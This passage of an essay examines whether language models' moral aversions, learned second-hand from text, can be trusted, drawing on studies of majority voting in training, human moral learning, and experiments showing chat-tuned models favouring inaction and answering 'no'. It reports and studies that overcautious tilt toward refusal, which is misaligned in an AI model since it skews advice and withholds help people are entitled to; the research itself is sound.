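Repeated copying is more dangerous because each copy of this kind shrinks the gap between the two percentages by a fifth. A second model that learned from the first would be averse to about 69 per cent of harmful acts and 31 per cent of harmless ones, a ratio of about 2.2. After ten copies the figures would be about 53 and 47 per cent, and the aversion would carry almost no information about harm. The same arithmetic applies to people who repeat each other's opinions, so the defence of transmission works only if some writers in each generation have seen what the acts do.

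### What many writers know between them

The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, sets a limit on copying. If one thing influences another only through an intermediate, the last can't hold more information about the first than the intermediate does. Outcomes influence a model trained only on text through what people write, so the model can't hold more information about outcomes than the text does, however large the network or clever the training. If raters add what they know, the limit applies to the text and the ratings together.

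The text can contain far more information than any one writer has. Suppose two writers each have the 80/20 aversion and their errors are independent. If both are averse to an act, their combined reactions have a ratio of 4 × 4, or 16. The debunker argued earlier that a model's ratio can't exceed 4, assuming that the model had only one yes-or-no human reaction to each act. A model that learned from many independent reactions could exceed 4 without violating the theorem.

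The theorem also concerns what a reader could extract with unlimited computation, which no person has. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that the classical measures neglect what learners with limited computing power can extract from data, and that computation can create information in this practical sense. For example, thousands of separate case notes might together show that a respected treatment hurts patients, though nobody had read them all. A network that combined the notes could give a warning that no person had been able to give. But it could not do this if the patients had never reported the pain, because the notes would not contain the evidence.

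### Taking a vote among writers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied how a model can outperform everyone who produced its training data. They first proved that imitation alone isn't enough in their setting. A perfect imitator makes each choice as often as the group does, so its average score equals the group's average, which can't be higher than the best member's score.

The imitator can do better if it favours its most probable answers. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and close to 0 the model nearly always gives its most probable answer. Zhang and colleagues show that favouring the most probable answers amounts to a majority vote among the people the model imitates. The vote beats the best of them if they make different mistakes, so that the right answer is usually the most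 common one even though each person often misses it.

They tested this with chess. They trained three models on games from a database of about a billion played online in 2023. The first model learned from players rated up to 1000, the second from players rated up to 1300 and the third from players rated up to 1500. The models were given only the moves and results, not the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. At higher temperatures this advantage disappeared. The third model never rose clearly above its limit.

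A closer analysis of the first model suggests why voting helped. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from about 23 to 30 per cent. The improvement was largest in a relatively small number of positions, as expected if voting removed occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a stronger player who makes random slips, while players near 1500 share more of their weaknesses. In the positions they could compare, the moves in the third model's training games were indeed less varied. They say the effect removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

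Moral writing contains random errors too. People condemn something because they are in a bad mood, misread the story they are commenting on, or excuse a friend. A model that gave the most common verdict would leave out most of these errors, much as Goldberg's formulas outperformed the clinicians they imitated because the formulas were more consistent.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained a small model on paragraphs about invented facts, written by 100 simulated experts who were each right about only a fifth of the facts. The model answered over 80 per cent of the questions correctly. It could do so because the experts' wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities, so the correct answer was usually the most common one even though most experts got it wrong.

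Mistakes usually vary much less on moral questions than on questions with many possible answers. If the question is whether an act is wrong, everyone who makes a mistake gives the same wrong answer. A vote is then right only if more than half of the writers are right, and writers who were right a fifth of the time would get nearly every vote wrong.

Abreu and colleagues accept that errors are rarely independent, since people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions. A model can still outperform its sources if the people who know a topic write about it more than others do. In a second experiment, each simulated expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts but wrote mainly about the areas it knew. With enough experts, almost all of the model's answers were correct.

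Moral text may not meet this condition. Hills discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, a man who opposes sexism but is bad at spotting subtler cases of it. Jones thinks he should have accepted the judgment of the women around him, who could spot them. A model will do what Peter should have done only if those women's judgments stand out in the text. If 10 people who know a harmless practice from experience defend it, 90 who know it only by reputation condemn it, and everyone writes one passage, 90 per cent of the passages will condemn it. For their view to be the more common one, the 10 would have to write more than nine passages each, but fear of disapproval gives them a reason to write less. A network might learn to give more weight to passages that show signs of experience, but next-word prediction rewards this only where it helps to predict the text.

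A third experiment is relevant to Hills's point about new cases. Abreu and colleagues asked a model questions that no single expert could have answered, because each required combining two facts from different experts. The model got 34 per cent right, compared with 20 per cent for simple guessing strategies, and over 60 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate step. A model might similarly combine one writer's knowledge of what an act does with another's knowledge of whom it affects, and reach a sound verdict on a case that nobody had discussed. But the experts in this experiment made no mistakes about their own facts, and combining what people know doesn't help if they all share a mistaken premise.

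### When writers share a lean

Voting strengthens shared errors for the same reason that it removes scattered ones. Suppose 60 per cent of writers condemn a practice. Among 25 writers drawn independently, a majority will condemn it about 85 per cent of the time, and among 101, about 98 per cent of the time. These figures are the same whether the condemnation is right or wrong. A model that had learned the 60/40 split exactly would condemn the practice in about 84 per cent of its answers at a temperature of 0.25, and in nearly all of them at a temperature close to 0.

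The table shows how a vote of 25 writers changes four kinds of aversion, again with invented figures. The first number in each pair is the share of harmful acts that cause aversion, and the second is the share of harmless acts that do.

| Kind of aversion | One writer | Ratio | Majority of 25 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 80% / 20% | 4 | Over 99.9% / under 0.1% | Over 2,000 |
| Weak but sound | 60% / 40% | 1.5 | 85% / 15% | 5.5 |
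| Unrelated to harm | 60% / 60% | 1 | 85% / 85% | 1 |
| Misleading | 40% / 60% | 0.67 | 15% / 85% | 0.18 |

The enormous ratio in the first row depends on 25 fully independent writers, who are hard to find. If all 25 were repeating the same earlier writer, the ratio would be only 4, the same as for one writer. The second row supports the transmission view more, since it suggests that a model could turn many people's faint sense that something is harmful into fairly strong evidence.

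The problem in the third row is less obvious. The vote leaves the aversion exactly as uninformative as before, but it hides disagreement that could serve as a warning. A reader of the original text would find two writers in five disagreeing with the majority and might look for a better reason to condemn the practice, whereas someone who asked a model that almost always gave the majority's verdict would see hardly any disagreement. In the fourth row, where people condemn harmless acts more often than harmful ones, the vote makes the aversion more misleading than any single writer's.

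Both Greene and the defenders of intuition would expect human aversions to everyday acts such as hitting, lying and stealing to resemble the first two rows. Many writers have seen what these acts do, and they probably make different mistakes about them, so a model's aversion can be about as informative as one person's, and perhaps more so. If Greene is right about disputes between groups, the aversions in those disputes are closer to the third row, and may reach the fourth where a group has learned to condemn something mostly harmless. Copying passes on this unreliability just as it passes on the reliability of aversions to everyday acts.

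The footbridge case shows why accurate copying is little evidence that a model's moral judgments are right. In Railton's informal polls, about 70 per cent of people would not push the man. If 25 people were drawn from such a group, a majority would refuse about 98 per cent of the time, and a model that gave the most common answer would refuse almost without exception. The same training text and copying would produce that refusal whether or not it is the correct answer. If Greene is right that the aversion misfires there, the model will have made a common human error nearly universal in its own answers. But if deliberate killing is wrong even when it saves more lives, the model will have removed the errors of the 30 per cent who would push.

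## Do people learn their own moral aversions first-hand?

Nearly everyone who refuses to push the man off the footbridge has never killed anybody, and most have never seen a killing. The view that the defence no longer holds for language models depends on a contrast between people, who supposedly learned their aversions from the consequences of acts, and models, which learned theirs from text and ratings. If people also learn their aversion to killing second-hand, this contrast is much weaker than it seems.

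### Aversions to acts people have never performed

Crockett asks how a model-free learner could rate violent acts it has never tried. Cushman, who led the pretend-harm study, published a similar theory the same year and faces the same question. Ayars (2016) examines his answers in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*

One answer is that a cached value can belong to a broad kind of act. Cushman's account needs this anyway, as Ayars points out, because many people condemn poisoning one person's drink to save five others, even though putting a substance in a drink hasn't led to bad outcomes in their past. A value attached to "harm a person" would cover the poisoning, and everyone has harmed people in small ways. An aversion to killing could then be partly first-hand, even in someone who has done nothing worse than shove a brother. But someone who shoves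 a brother learns only that hurting people upsets them, not how much worse death is than a bruise.

Cushman also suggests that pushing gets its bad rating partly from pushes that people have seen, on a playground or in a film. A child who watches a playmate get pushed, fall and cry sees a real outcome, even though someone else did the pushing. But the falls in a film are scripted, so an aversion learned from films is second-hand, like one learned from novels.

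It is also uncertain how well observation trains the model-free system. Researchers look for its prediction errors in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that tracks reward. Crockett cites a study in which learning by observation and learning by experience engaged similar brain structures, but Ayars calls the evidence tentative. One study that Ayars cites found prediction-error signals in the upper part of the striatum when people watched others, another did not, and a third concluded that the striatum is less involved when an outcome follows from someone else's action. According to Ayars, Cushman accepts that these signals seem weaker than those from direct experience.

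Crockett adds that people can also learn aversions through instruction and simulation. Parents tell children that hurting people is forbidden and warn them what will happen if they do it. A learner can also imagine an act and update the act's rating as if the imagined result had happened. In computer science, algorithms that combine real and imagined trials are called Dyna.

Suppose someone has never shot at anybody, so their rating of shooting starts at 0, and each time they imagine doing it they rate the result at −10. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first rehearsal lowers the rating to −3, the second to −5.1, and the fifth to about −8.3. The person now has a strong aversion to shooting without ever having done it. The rehearsals turned what the person already believed into a quick rating, but added no information about shooting. Most people's beliefs about shooting come from news, films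 and other people.

Simulation can also weaken an aversion. Crockett suggests that this lets cached ratings adapt when the model-based system detects that the world has changed. Taken literally, this means that repeatedly imagining the footbridge case could remove the aversion to pushing. If pushing starts at −10 and each careful rehearsal ends in a net result worth +4, the rating rises to −5.8, then to about −2.9 and −0.8, and becomes positive on the fourth rehearsal. If people who have thought about the case many times still recoil from pushing, then either they learn from imagination much more slowly than this or their reluctance comes from the fixed reflex in Crockett's theory.

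### Fears learned from shocks, from watching and from words

Fear is easier to study than moral aversion, because experimenters can control how people acquire it. *Social modulation of decision-making*, a review of research on several species, describes an experiment that Olsson and Phelps published in 2004. They compared people who learned to fear a picure because it came with shocks, people who watched someone else get the shocks, and people who only heard that shocks would come. All three groups showed a fear response when they saw the picture. The researchers also used backward masking, in which a second image replaces the picture so quickly that viewers aren't aware of having seen it. People who had felt the shocks or watched someone else get them still reacted, but people who had only heard about them did not.

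So words alone could create a fear, but the fear apparently depended on awareness. If moral aversions work the same way, a person who has only heard that an act is wrong may need to recognize the act consciously before feeling anything, while someone who has seen its victims may react sooner.

People also usually learn about danger second-hand, according to *Prefrontal cortex, amygdala, and threat processing*, a review of research on fear. Children, for example, learn to fear germs because adults mention them and take care to avoid them. Brain scans show activity in several of the same regions whether people learn about a threat from instruction, observation or direct experience. One drawback, according to the review, is that people can develop strong fears of events they have imagined but never experienced.

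These experiments have limited bearing on morality. Fear of a picture is a response to a cue that predicts harm to oneself, whereas a moral aversion is a reluctance to do something to somebody else. The experiments show that second-hand information can produce a bodily reaction in people, but they don't show how much of anyone's morality began that way.

### Learning from other people's pain

The strongest case for first-hand moral learning comes from work by the psychologist James Blair, which Crockett cites. Blair, who studied psychopathy, proposed that other people's distress is unpleasant without any learning, as an electric shock is, so a child who hits, insults or deceives someone sees the distress that follows and gradually comes to dislike the act itself. Psychopaths respond less than other people to signs of distress, and they have trouble learning to avoid acts that turn out badly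 for them, even when morality isn't involved. Both weaknesses would disrupt this kind of learning.

Blair's account also explains why a child who sees tears should count them as a bad result, which the learning rule leaves open. On his view, children start out disposed to dislike tears. This explains how the learning starts, but it doesn't show that the disposition is morally correct. The evidence from psychopathy fits other theories too. For example, someone who is unmoved by distress might learn the same moral rules as everyone else but care less about them.

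What people learn from watching someone else also depends partly on how far they share that person's distress. In *Vicarious Fear Learning Depends on Empathic Appraisals and Trait Empathy*, some participants deliberately increased their empathy while they watched another person undergo an unpleasant procedure. They later reacted most strongly to the cue that had accompanied the procedure, even though the other person was no longer there. The effect was larger in people who were more empathic by temperament.

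Lockwood, Klein-Flügge, Crockett and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, tested how people learn from harm they themselves cause. The final analysis covered 9,792 choices by 36 people. The task worked like the game with two spaceships, except that participants chose between two pictures. Each picture usually led to its own coloured zone, where a further choice produced either a painful electric shock or no shock. The shocks were for the participant in some blocks and for a stranger in others. At the end, each person received a tenth of the shocks accumulated for them.

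As in that game, the rare trips to the unusual zone distinguish the two kinds of learning. After a rare trip that ends in a shock, a model-free learner avoids the picture it started with, while a model-based learner chooses that picture again. Lockwood and colleagues estimated the balance between the two on a scale from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based). The average was 0.55 when participants were protecting themselves and 0.45 when protecting the stranger.

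The gap is modest, but it could change a close decision. Suppose that after a rare trip a picture's model-based rating is +1 and its model-free rating is −1. The weighted total is +0.1 when the participant's own shocks are at stake, so they would lean towards the picture, and −0.1 when the stranger's are, so they would lean away from it. Most of the difference came from participants dropping a picture after it had led to a shock for the stranger. Lockwood and colleagues think this makes lack of effort an unlikely explanation, though they don't rule it out. They also say participants may have been using a model slightly more complex than the pure model-free one.

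The link with moral judgment is less clear. Participants who learned in a more model-free way for the stranger were also more opposed to harming one innocent person to help several others. The correlation was 0.37, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.62, but this was an exploratory result from a small sample. Participants also judged 23 harmful acts that differed in how much suffering they caused and how unpleasant they would be to perform. Several measures of model-free learning were associated with sensitivity to suffering, but none was significantly associated with sensitivity to the unpleasantness of the act. This is the opposite of what one would expect if model-free learning mainly produces aversions to acts. Lockwood and colleagues note that model-free learning responds directly to recent outcomes, which may explain the result.

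The experiment shows that adults can learn quickly from harm to a stranger, but not that they learned their aversion to hitting or killing this way. Participants also had little contact with the harm itself. The shocks came at the end, so during the task participants found out only whether a choice would result in one. Their learning therefore depended on accurate reports about the results of their own choices, not on hearing anyone cry out.

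### Whether different histories produce different judgments

If first-hand outcomes shape moral judgments, people with different experiences of violence should judge violence differently. Ayars finds little evidence that they do. Boys use more physical aggression than girls in many cultures, and they watch and play more violent entertainment. Ayars expects a longer history of bad results to make people condemn pushing someone off the footbridge more, so men should condemn it more than women do. But in an online survey of 8,778 people, men were slightly more willing than women to accept sacrifices like this one. Ayars also argues that people from different cultures and educational backgrounds give similar answers, although some of them have seen far more violence than others.

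None of these comparisons measured anyone's history. Under the learning rule, a cached value also settles near the average result of an act, whereas the comparisons assume that it keeps getting worse each time the act ends badly. If every push has the same bad result and the learning rate is 0.3, ten pushes bring the rating 97 per cent of the way to its final level, and another ninety would hardly change it. After that, the rating depends on how pushes usually turn out. If many of the pushes in boys' rough play end in laughter, men could have a milder rating than women, which is what the survey suggests.

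This reply reconciles the learning account with the survey, but the survey then can't support the account, which would have fit the opposite result too. If men had been more opposed to pushing, a supporter could have said that their pushes had ended worse. Ayars anticipates a related reply, that a small and unavoidable amount of experience is enough to form the aversion, and says that it needs its own evidence. A proper test would record what happened when particular children pushed others and then compare their later judgments.

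The similarity between cultures is also weaker than Ayars suggests. Awad and colleagues' later survey found the same ordering of the dilemmas in all 42 countries it covered, but the strength of the pattern varied widely. Local experience could account for some of that variation, but so could local teaching.

Ayars finds it doubtful that nearly all children have had the necessary experience by the age of 3, when some already condemn pushing the man. This is perhaps the least convincing of the objections, since nearly all 3-year-olds have pushed someone. It is harder for the learning account to explain why people condemn pushing the man with a long pole as readily as pushing him by hand, although hardly anyone has pushed people with poles. A rating for "harm a person" could explain this, but then it is less clear why bodily force should matter in the other dilemmas.

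Ayars raises a more basic doubt about whether aversions explain moral judgments at all. A man who sees an armed robbery at his favourite café might be unable to bear going to cafés afterwards. His aversion comes straight from experience, but he doesn't think it's wrong for other people to go to cafés. Ayars adds that the participants in the pretend-harm study surely didn't think it wrong to hit a plastic pipe with a hammer, however unpleasant they found it. Aversion must therefore combine with something else to become a judgment of wrongness, and Ayars suggests that this is the recognition that an act breaks a moral rule.

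Learning from experience also doesn't easily explain why people think it worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. Cushman argues that setting out to harm somebody has usually ended in distress and punishment. Ayars replies that intended harm should be compared with harm that a person foresees but doesn't intend, which may hurt the victim just as badly. Punishment doesn't clearly separate the two either, since a child who grabs something from a crowded shelf, knowing that the other things will fall and break, still gets into trouble. Crockett's explanation, that people stop thinking ahead when they reach a bad outcome, mostly avoids this objection, but it does so by relying on a fixed reflex rather than on anything people learn from outcomes.

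Ayars doesn't regard these objections as decisive. The doubt about aversion and wrongness seems the strongest, but it is compatible with a combined view in which people learn a rule and a trained aversion gives the rule its force. In the footbridge case, a person would recognize that pushing breaks a rule against deliberately harming others and would also feel an aversion to pushing. They could have learned that aversion first-hand even if they learned the rule entirely from other people.

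### Learning rules from examples

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues explain how children could acquire such rules without an inborn moral grammar and without an emotional reaction to each kind of act. Their account relies on the size principle, which psychologists also use to explain how children learn words. If two rules fit the examples a learner has met, the narrower rule becomes more probable, because the broader one would have allowed examples that never came up.

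For example, suppose a child is choosing between a rule against hurting animals and a broader rule that also forbids letting them come to harm. There are ten ways of breaking the narrow rule and twenty ways of breaking the broad one, and each way is equally likely to come up as an example. The child hears an adult scold someone for kicking a dog. That example had a 1 in 10 chance of coming up under the narrow rule and a 1 in 20 chance under the broad one, so it favours the narrow rule by 2 to 1. Five examples, all of people actively hurting animals, favour it by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32 to 1. A child who started with no preference should now be about 97 per cent confident of the narrow rule, because under the broad rule at least one of the examples would probably have involved neglect.

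*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* argues that children could use scant and ambiguous evidence to learn rules narrower than utilitarian ones. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, discuss experiments in which a single example was enough. After one example of a person intentionally causing a forbidden outcome, participants inferred that the rule prohibited causing the outcome but not allowing it. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have noticed that most rules they know are of this kind and so expect the next one to be as well, though the inference might instead reflect an inborn bias. If nine in ten familiar rules are about causing, the odds that a new rule is too start at 9 to 1, and one example that is twice as likely under such a rule raises them to 18 to 1.

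If this account is right, the contrast between people and models is much weaker. The child in the example doesn't need to see an injured dog. The child learns from which acts adults condemn, and human text contains a vast amount of the same kind of evidence. A child still has to work out what a rule forbids, but doing so doesn't test whether the rule prevents harm.

Nichols argues in *Rational Rules* that parts of our moral system have rational credentials because people acquire them by rational inference. But rational inference from examples can show which rule a community follows without showing that the rule is good. In a review of the book, May notes that Nichols similarly explains how people learn parochial rules, such as a rule against stealing that protects only members of their own community. A child in such a community would be reasoning well in learning that rule.

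Nichols adds that some central moral rules are also rational in another sense, because they help people achieve common goals. This holds whether a particular child learned the rules by getting hurt or by hearing stories. So on the rule-learning account, the case for thinking an aversion tracks harm depends mainly on the experience of the community that taught it. A defender of language models' copied aversions appeals to that same experience.

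### What people have that models lack

People's moral learning still differs from a language model's. Nearly everyone has hurt other people and been hurt by them. Children who hear that hitting is wrong have usually felt what a blow is like, so the instruction connects with something they already know. The fear experiments suggest that such experience affects how an aversion works, since fears that people learned first-hand or by watching others could operate without awareness, while fears learned from words alone could not. A language model has read many descriptions of pain, but its usual training includes no blow to compare them with.

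First-hand experience also lets people check their teachers. Suppose a child thinks a parent is equally likely to be well informed or guessing. A well-informed parent would be right 95 per cent of the time, and a guessing parent half the time. The parent tells the child five things, including that stoves burn and that dogs bite if you tease them, and the child finds that all five are true. Each true claim multiplies the odds that the parent is well informed by 1.9, so after five the odds are about 25 to 1. The child then has good reason to believe the parent's warnings about things the child will never try, provided that the parent knows as much about those as about stoves. A model in pretraining can learn which texts agree with one another, but it can't test their claims through first-hand experience.

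Experience can also correct people's moral beliefs throughout their lives. An adult who thinks a blunt remark is harmless may see it hurt a friend, and one who grew up fearing a neighbouring group may find that its members are kind. But this correction depends on first-hand experience. It works well for blunt remarks, lies and broken promises, which are common, and barely at all for killing, because few people ever kill and almost nobody does so to find out whether it is as bad as they have heard.

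None of these advantages guarantees accuracy. A bodily reaction can make a mistaken aversion harder to lose, just as people can strongly fear imagined dangers. The advantages also vary from one act to another. Most people's aversion to hitting rests partly on their own experience. Their aversion to torture may draw partly on having been in pain, while their disapproval of selling votes probably comes almost entirely from what others have told them.

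### What rejecting second-hand learning would cost

The view that the defence lapses therefore faces a dilemma. If an aversion deserves credit only when its holder learned it first-hand, a language model's aversions deserve none, but neither do many human ones. Most people learned from others that slavery, torture and massacre are terrible, and it would be absurd to give their horror of slavery no credit because they have never owned a slave or been one. If aversions learned second-hand can deserve credit, a model's aversions aren't disqualified just because it learned them that way. A critic would have to show that the model's sources were bad or that the copying lost too much.

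The best reply is that second-hand learning is trustworthy when it builds on first-hand experience. Someone who has been hurt and confined can understand much of what slavery involves, even though no ordinary experience comes close to it. This reply preserves a real difference between people and models, and it fits the evidence that empathy strengthens learning by observation. But it also requires that the experience make the aversion more accurate, not just more vivid. That is plausible where the experience resembles the act, as being hit resembles being beaten. It is much less plausible for selling votes, because the person has no more first-hand experience of the damage than the model does.

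A critic could also conclude that most human moral aversions deserve less trust than people give them. That would be consistent, but it would give up much of what the defenders of intuition want to protect. Greene is more sceptical than they are, but he doesn't draw that conclusion, because he counts culture and genes among the ways of learning from trial and error.

People and models therefore differ at most in how much of their aversion is first-hand, and the size of that difference depends on the act. It is largest for everyday physical harms, because people have felt and seen the results themselves. Human writers also know most about these harms, so a model's second-hand aversions to them have the best sources. For acts that almost nobody has witnessed, both the model and the people who condemn them have poorer sources.

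## What language models' omission bias shows about copying

Good sources help a language model only if training copies them faithfully. One way to check this is to look at omission bias, which psychologists have studied in people since about 1990. Omission bias is a preference for inaction that persists even when the question is reframed so that inaction leads to the opposite outcome. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that advises letting an operation go ahead if it is already scheduled, but advises against scheduling the same operation if it is not. The patient's condition is the same in both cases, so the medical evidence can't explain the different advice.

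### Three predictions

If copying is faithful, a model should show omission bias about as strongly as people do and have no biases that people lack. If tuning adds distortion, the model should differ from people in ways it didn't before tuning. If the model favours majority opinion, it should exaggerate leans that people already have but not create new ones.

A finding that models have "more" omission bias than people counts against faithful copying but fits both of the other predictions. Suppose 60 per cent of people favour inaction in some dilemma (odds of 1.5 to 1), and 90 per cent of a model's answers do (9 to 1). The model may have sharpened the majority's preference. Raising people's odds to the power of 5.4, as a temperature of about 0.18 would do, gives 9 to 1. Or tuning may have added a tilt towards inaction that multiplies the odds by 6 in every dilemma, which also gives 9 to 1.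 The table shows what each process would do in other dilemmas.

| People who favour inaction | Faithful copy | Sharpened majority | Added tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| 60% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 86% |
| 40% | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| 30% | 30% | 1% | 72% |

Dilemmas in which most people favour inaction are therefore almost useless for distinguishing sharpening from tilt. Dilemmas in which people are evenly divided or prefer to act are more informative.

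### People and models on the same dilemmas

The main comparison with people comes from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). In its first study, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1) answered 22 dilemmas. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), 13 were moral dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine were collective action problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

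In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than people did. Because people also favor inaction, we can't tell from this result whether the models exaggerate the human preference (sharpening) or have a separate bias toward inaction (tilt).

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that in collective action problems, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time on average when it required only inaction. People showed no overall preference for inaction that a majority vote could exaggerate. The figures look more like the result of two added biases, one towards altruism and one towards inaction. If each multiplies the odds of a choice by about 11.5, they cancel out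 when altruism requires action. When it requires only inaction, they combine to give odds of about 132 to 1 for the altruistic option, which matches the observed 99.25 per cent.

This is the study's best evidence of distortion, but it compares the models with survey respondents rather than with the people who wrote the training text. Those writers may have leaned towards inaction more than the respondents did.

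### A tendency to say no

The second study had 474 participants (490 in an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*) and used reworded dilemmas. It found the same omission bias and also a tendency in most of the models to answer "no". The two are easy to confuse, because "no" often means doing nothing. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model answers "no" both to "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and to "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" Omission bias could explain the first answer, which recommends inaction, but not the second, which recommends action.

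A third study, with 491 participants, used everyday dilemmas adapted from r/AmITheAsshole. The models again showed both biases, but according to Dolan, the human participants did not. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models.

This seems to rule out a majority vote, since a vote can't exaggerate a bias that people don't have. But a gap of 4.6 points may be a small lean and not just noise, and a bias too small to notice in people could become obvious in a model that exaggerates majorities. If people said "no" 52.3 per cent of the time and "yes" 47.7 per cent, the sharpening in the table would raise "no" to about 62 per cent, a gap of 24 points, which is well within the models' range. This calculation assumes closely balanced dilemmas and a real human lean towards "no", neither of which is certain.

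### Where the biases enter

Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat-tuned version showed strong omission and "no" biases. Neither the pretrained version nor Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments, showed these strong biases. The distortion view predicts this result, and Cheung and colleagues conclude that both biases probably arise when developers tune models as chatbots.

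A pretrained model might show no bias only because developers haven't yet trained it to answer questions, so it answers them erratically. Centaur is a useful control because its training taught it to respond as participants in experiments do. It also suggests that further training need not produce these biases, and that the content of the training matters. But this is one family of models, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that pretraining was the primary cause of cognitive biases more generally. It also found that random variation between training runs had only a small effect.

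The two findings may be compatible. *Planted in Pretraining* examines whether biases are already present after pretraining and surface during tuning, or whether the tuning data shape them. A model could learn to favour inaction from pretraining text but show this bias only after tuning has taught it to give short, definite advice. Comparing the model before and after tuning would then show when the bias appears but not where it came from.

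Even a bias caused by tuning might be an exaggerated majority view. Suppose a pretrained model favours inaction 60 per cent of the time, and raters prefer the answer recommending inaction 60 per cent of the time. Under the preference-tuning formula given earlier, with β at 3, the tuned model will favour inaction about 84 per cent of the time. Tuning has exaggerated a lean that the raters share with the text, even though they have no special liking for cautious answers. So even if we find that a departure from human judgment begins with tuning, we can't tell from that whether tuning introduced a new lean or strengthened an old one.

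### A larger test without people

Lee and colleagues built a larger test called OMIT. They took 680 ambiguous scenarios from an existing collection and had a language model write two versions of each. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer and left it suffering in the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to tell him to kill the deer. In the second, he is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop him. Answering "no" leaves the deer to suffer in the first version but lets the friend kill it in the second.

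A model that says "no" to both versions counts as showing omission bias, and one that says "yes" to both counts as showing action bias. A "yes" and a "no" count as consistent, because both answers lead to the same outcome for the deer. The omission bias rate is the share of pairs with two "no" answers.

Lee and colleagues tested eight models on 218 of these pairs. In each of the three families with models of two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate:

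| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.55 (12 billion parameters) | 0.30 (27 billion) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.49 (8 billion) | 0.11 (70 billion) |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.27 (9 billion) | 0.17 (27 billion) |

The other two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.45 and 0.06. Lee and colleagues don't claim a general rule about model size, because models within a family may also differ in their training data and tuning.

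These omission bias rates are higher than they would be for a random selection of the same scenarios. Lee and colleagues had a model answer each pair while following one of five moral philosophies, and kept the pairs on which at least two philosophies consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The average omission bias rate was 0.30 on the pairs they kept, 0.17 on a random sample of all 657 usable pairs, and 0.12 on a random sample of the pairs they left out. This selection makes differences between models easier to see, but 0.30 is therefore not an estimate of how often models show omission bias in moral questions generally.

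OMIT also has no human participants, so its results can't show whether the models copy people faithfully. If people would score 0.10 on these pairs, the larger Llama model copies them closely and the smaller one greatly exaggerates their bias. If people would score 0.45, the smaller model copies them closely and the larger one has lost most of the bias.

Another difficulty is that "no" means inaction in every OMIT question, so a model that said "no" to everything would get the maximum score without preferring inaction. The tendency to say "no" that Cheung and colleagues found could therefore account for part of the scores. There is some reason to suspect this, because GPT-4o, the one exception to the tendency named in the earlier version of their paper, had the lowest rate of any model on OMIT, at 0.06. Researchers could separate the two biases by rewording half of the questions so that "yes"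 means inaction.

A supplementary test added GPT-4o and four other models: Grok 4.3 (0.12), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.18), DeepSeek Chat (0.22) and GLM-4.6 (0.25). Omission bias therefore persists in fairly recent models, though at rates well below that of the smaller Gemma model.

Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers are harder to explain as an exaggerated human preference for inaction, because they lean towards action. It answered "yes" to both versions of 23 per cent of the pairs and "no" to both versions of only 6 per cent. Its developer's choices in training are a more likely explanation.

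### How prompts change the answers

Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts intended to reduce the bias. The table gives averages for the eight models.

| Prompt | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Think step by step | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| State a principle, then apply it | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
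| Answer, imagine the reverse case, answer again | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

Prompting the models to think step by step more than halved the omission bias rate, but action bias more than doubled, so the share of inconsistent pairs fell only from 36 to 28 per cent. The two kinds of inconsistency were then equally common on average, which is roughly what we would expect from a model whose answers flip at random, with no overall preference for inaction. But the smaller Gemma model now answered "yes" to both versions more often than "no" to both, while the smaller Llama model still strongly favoured "no".

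The prompts that asked for a tentative answer before the reasoning made the bias worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that starts out preferring inaction uses its reasoning to justify that preference, whereas a model that first states a principle can apply it to both versions. In one scenario, a doctor's colleague is illegally giving free medicine to the poor. The larger Llama model had said "no" both to reporting the colleague and to withdrawing a report. When it reasoned step by step, it weighed the patients' need for the medicine and favoured protecting the supply in both versions.

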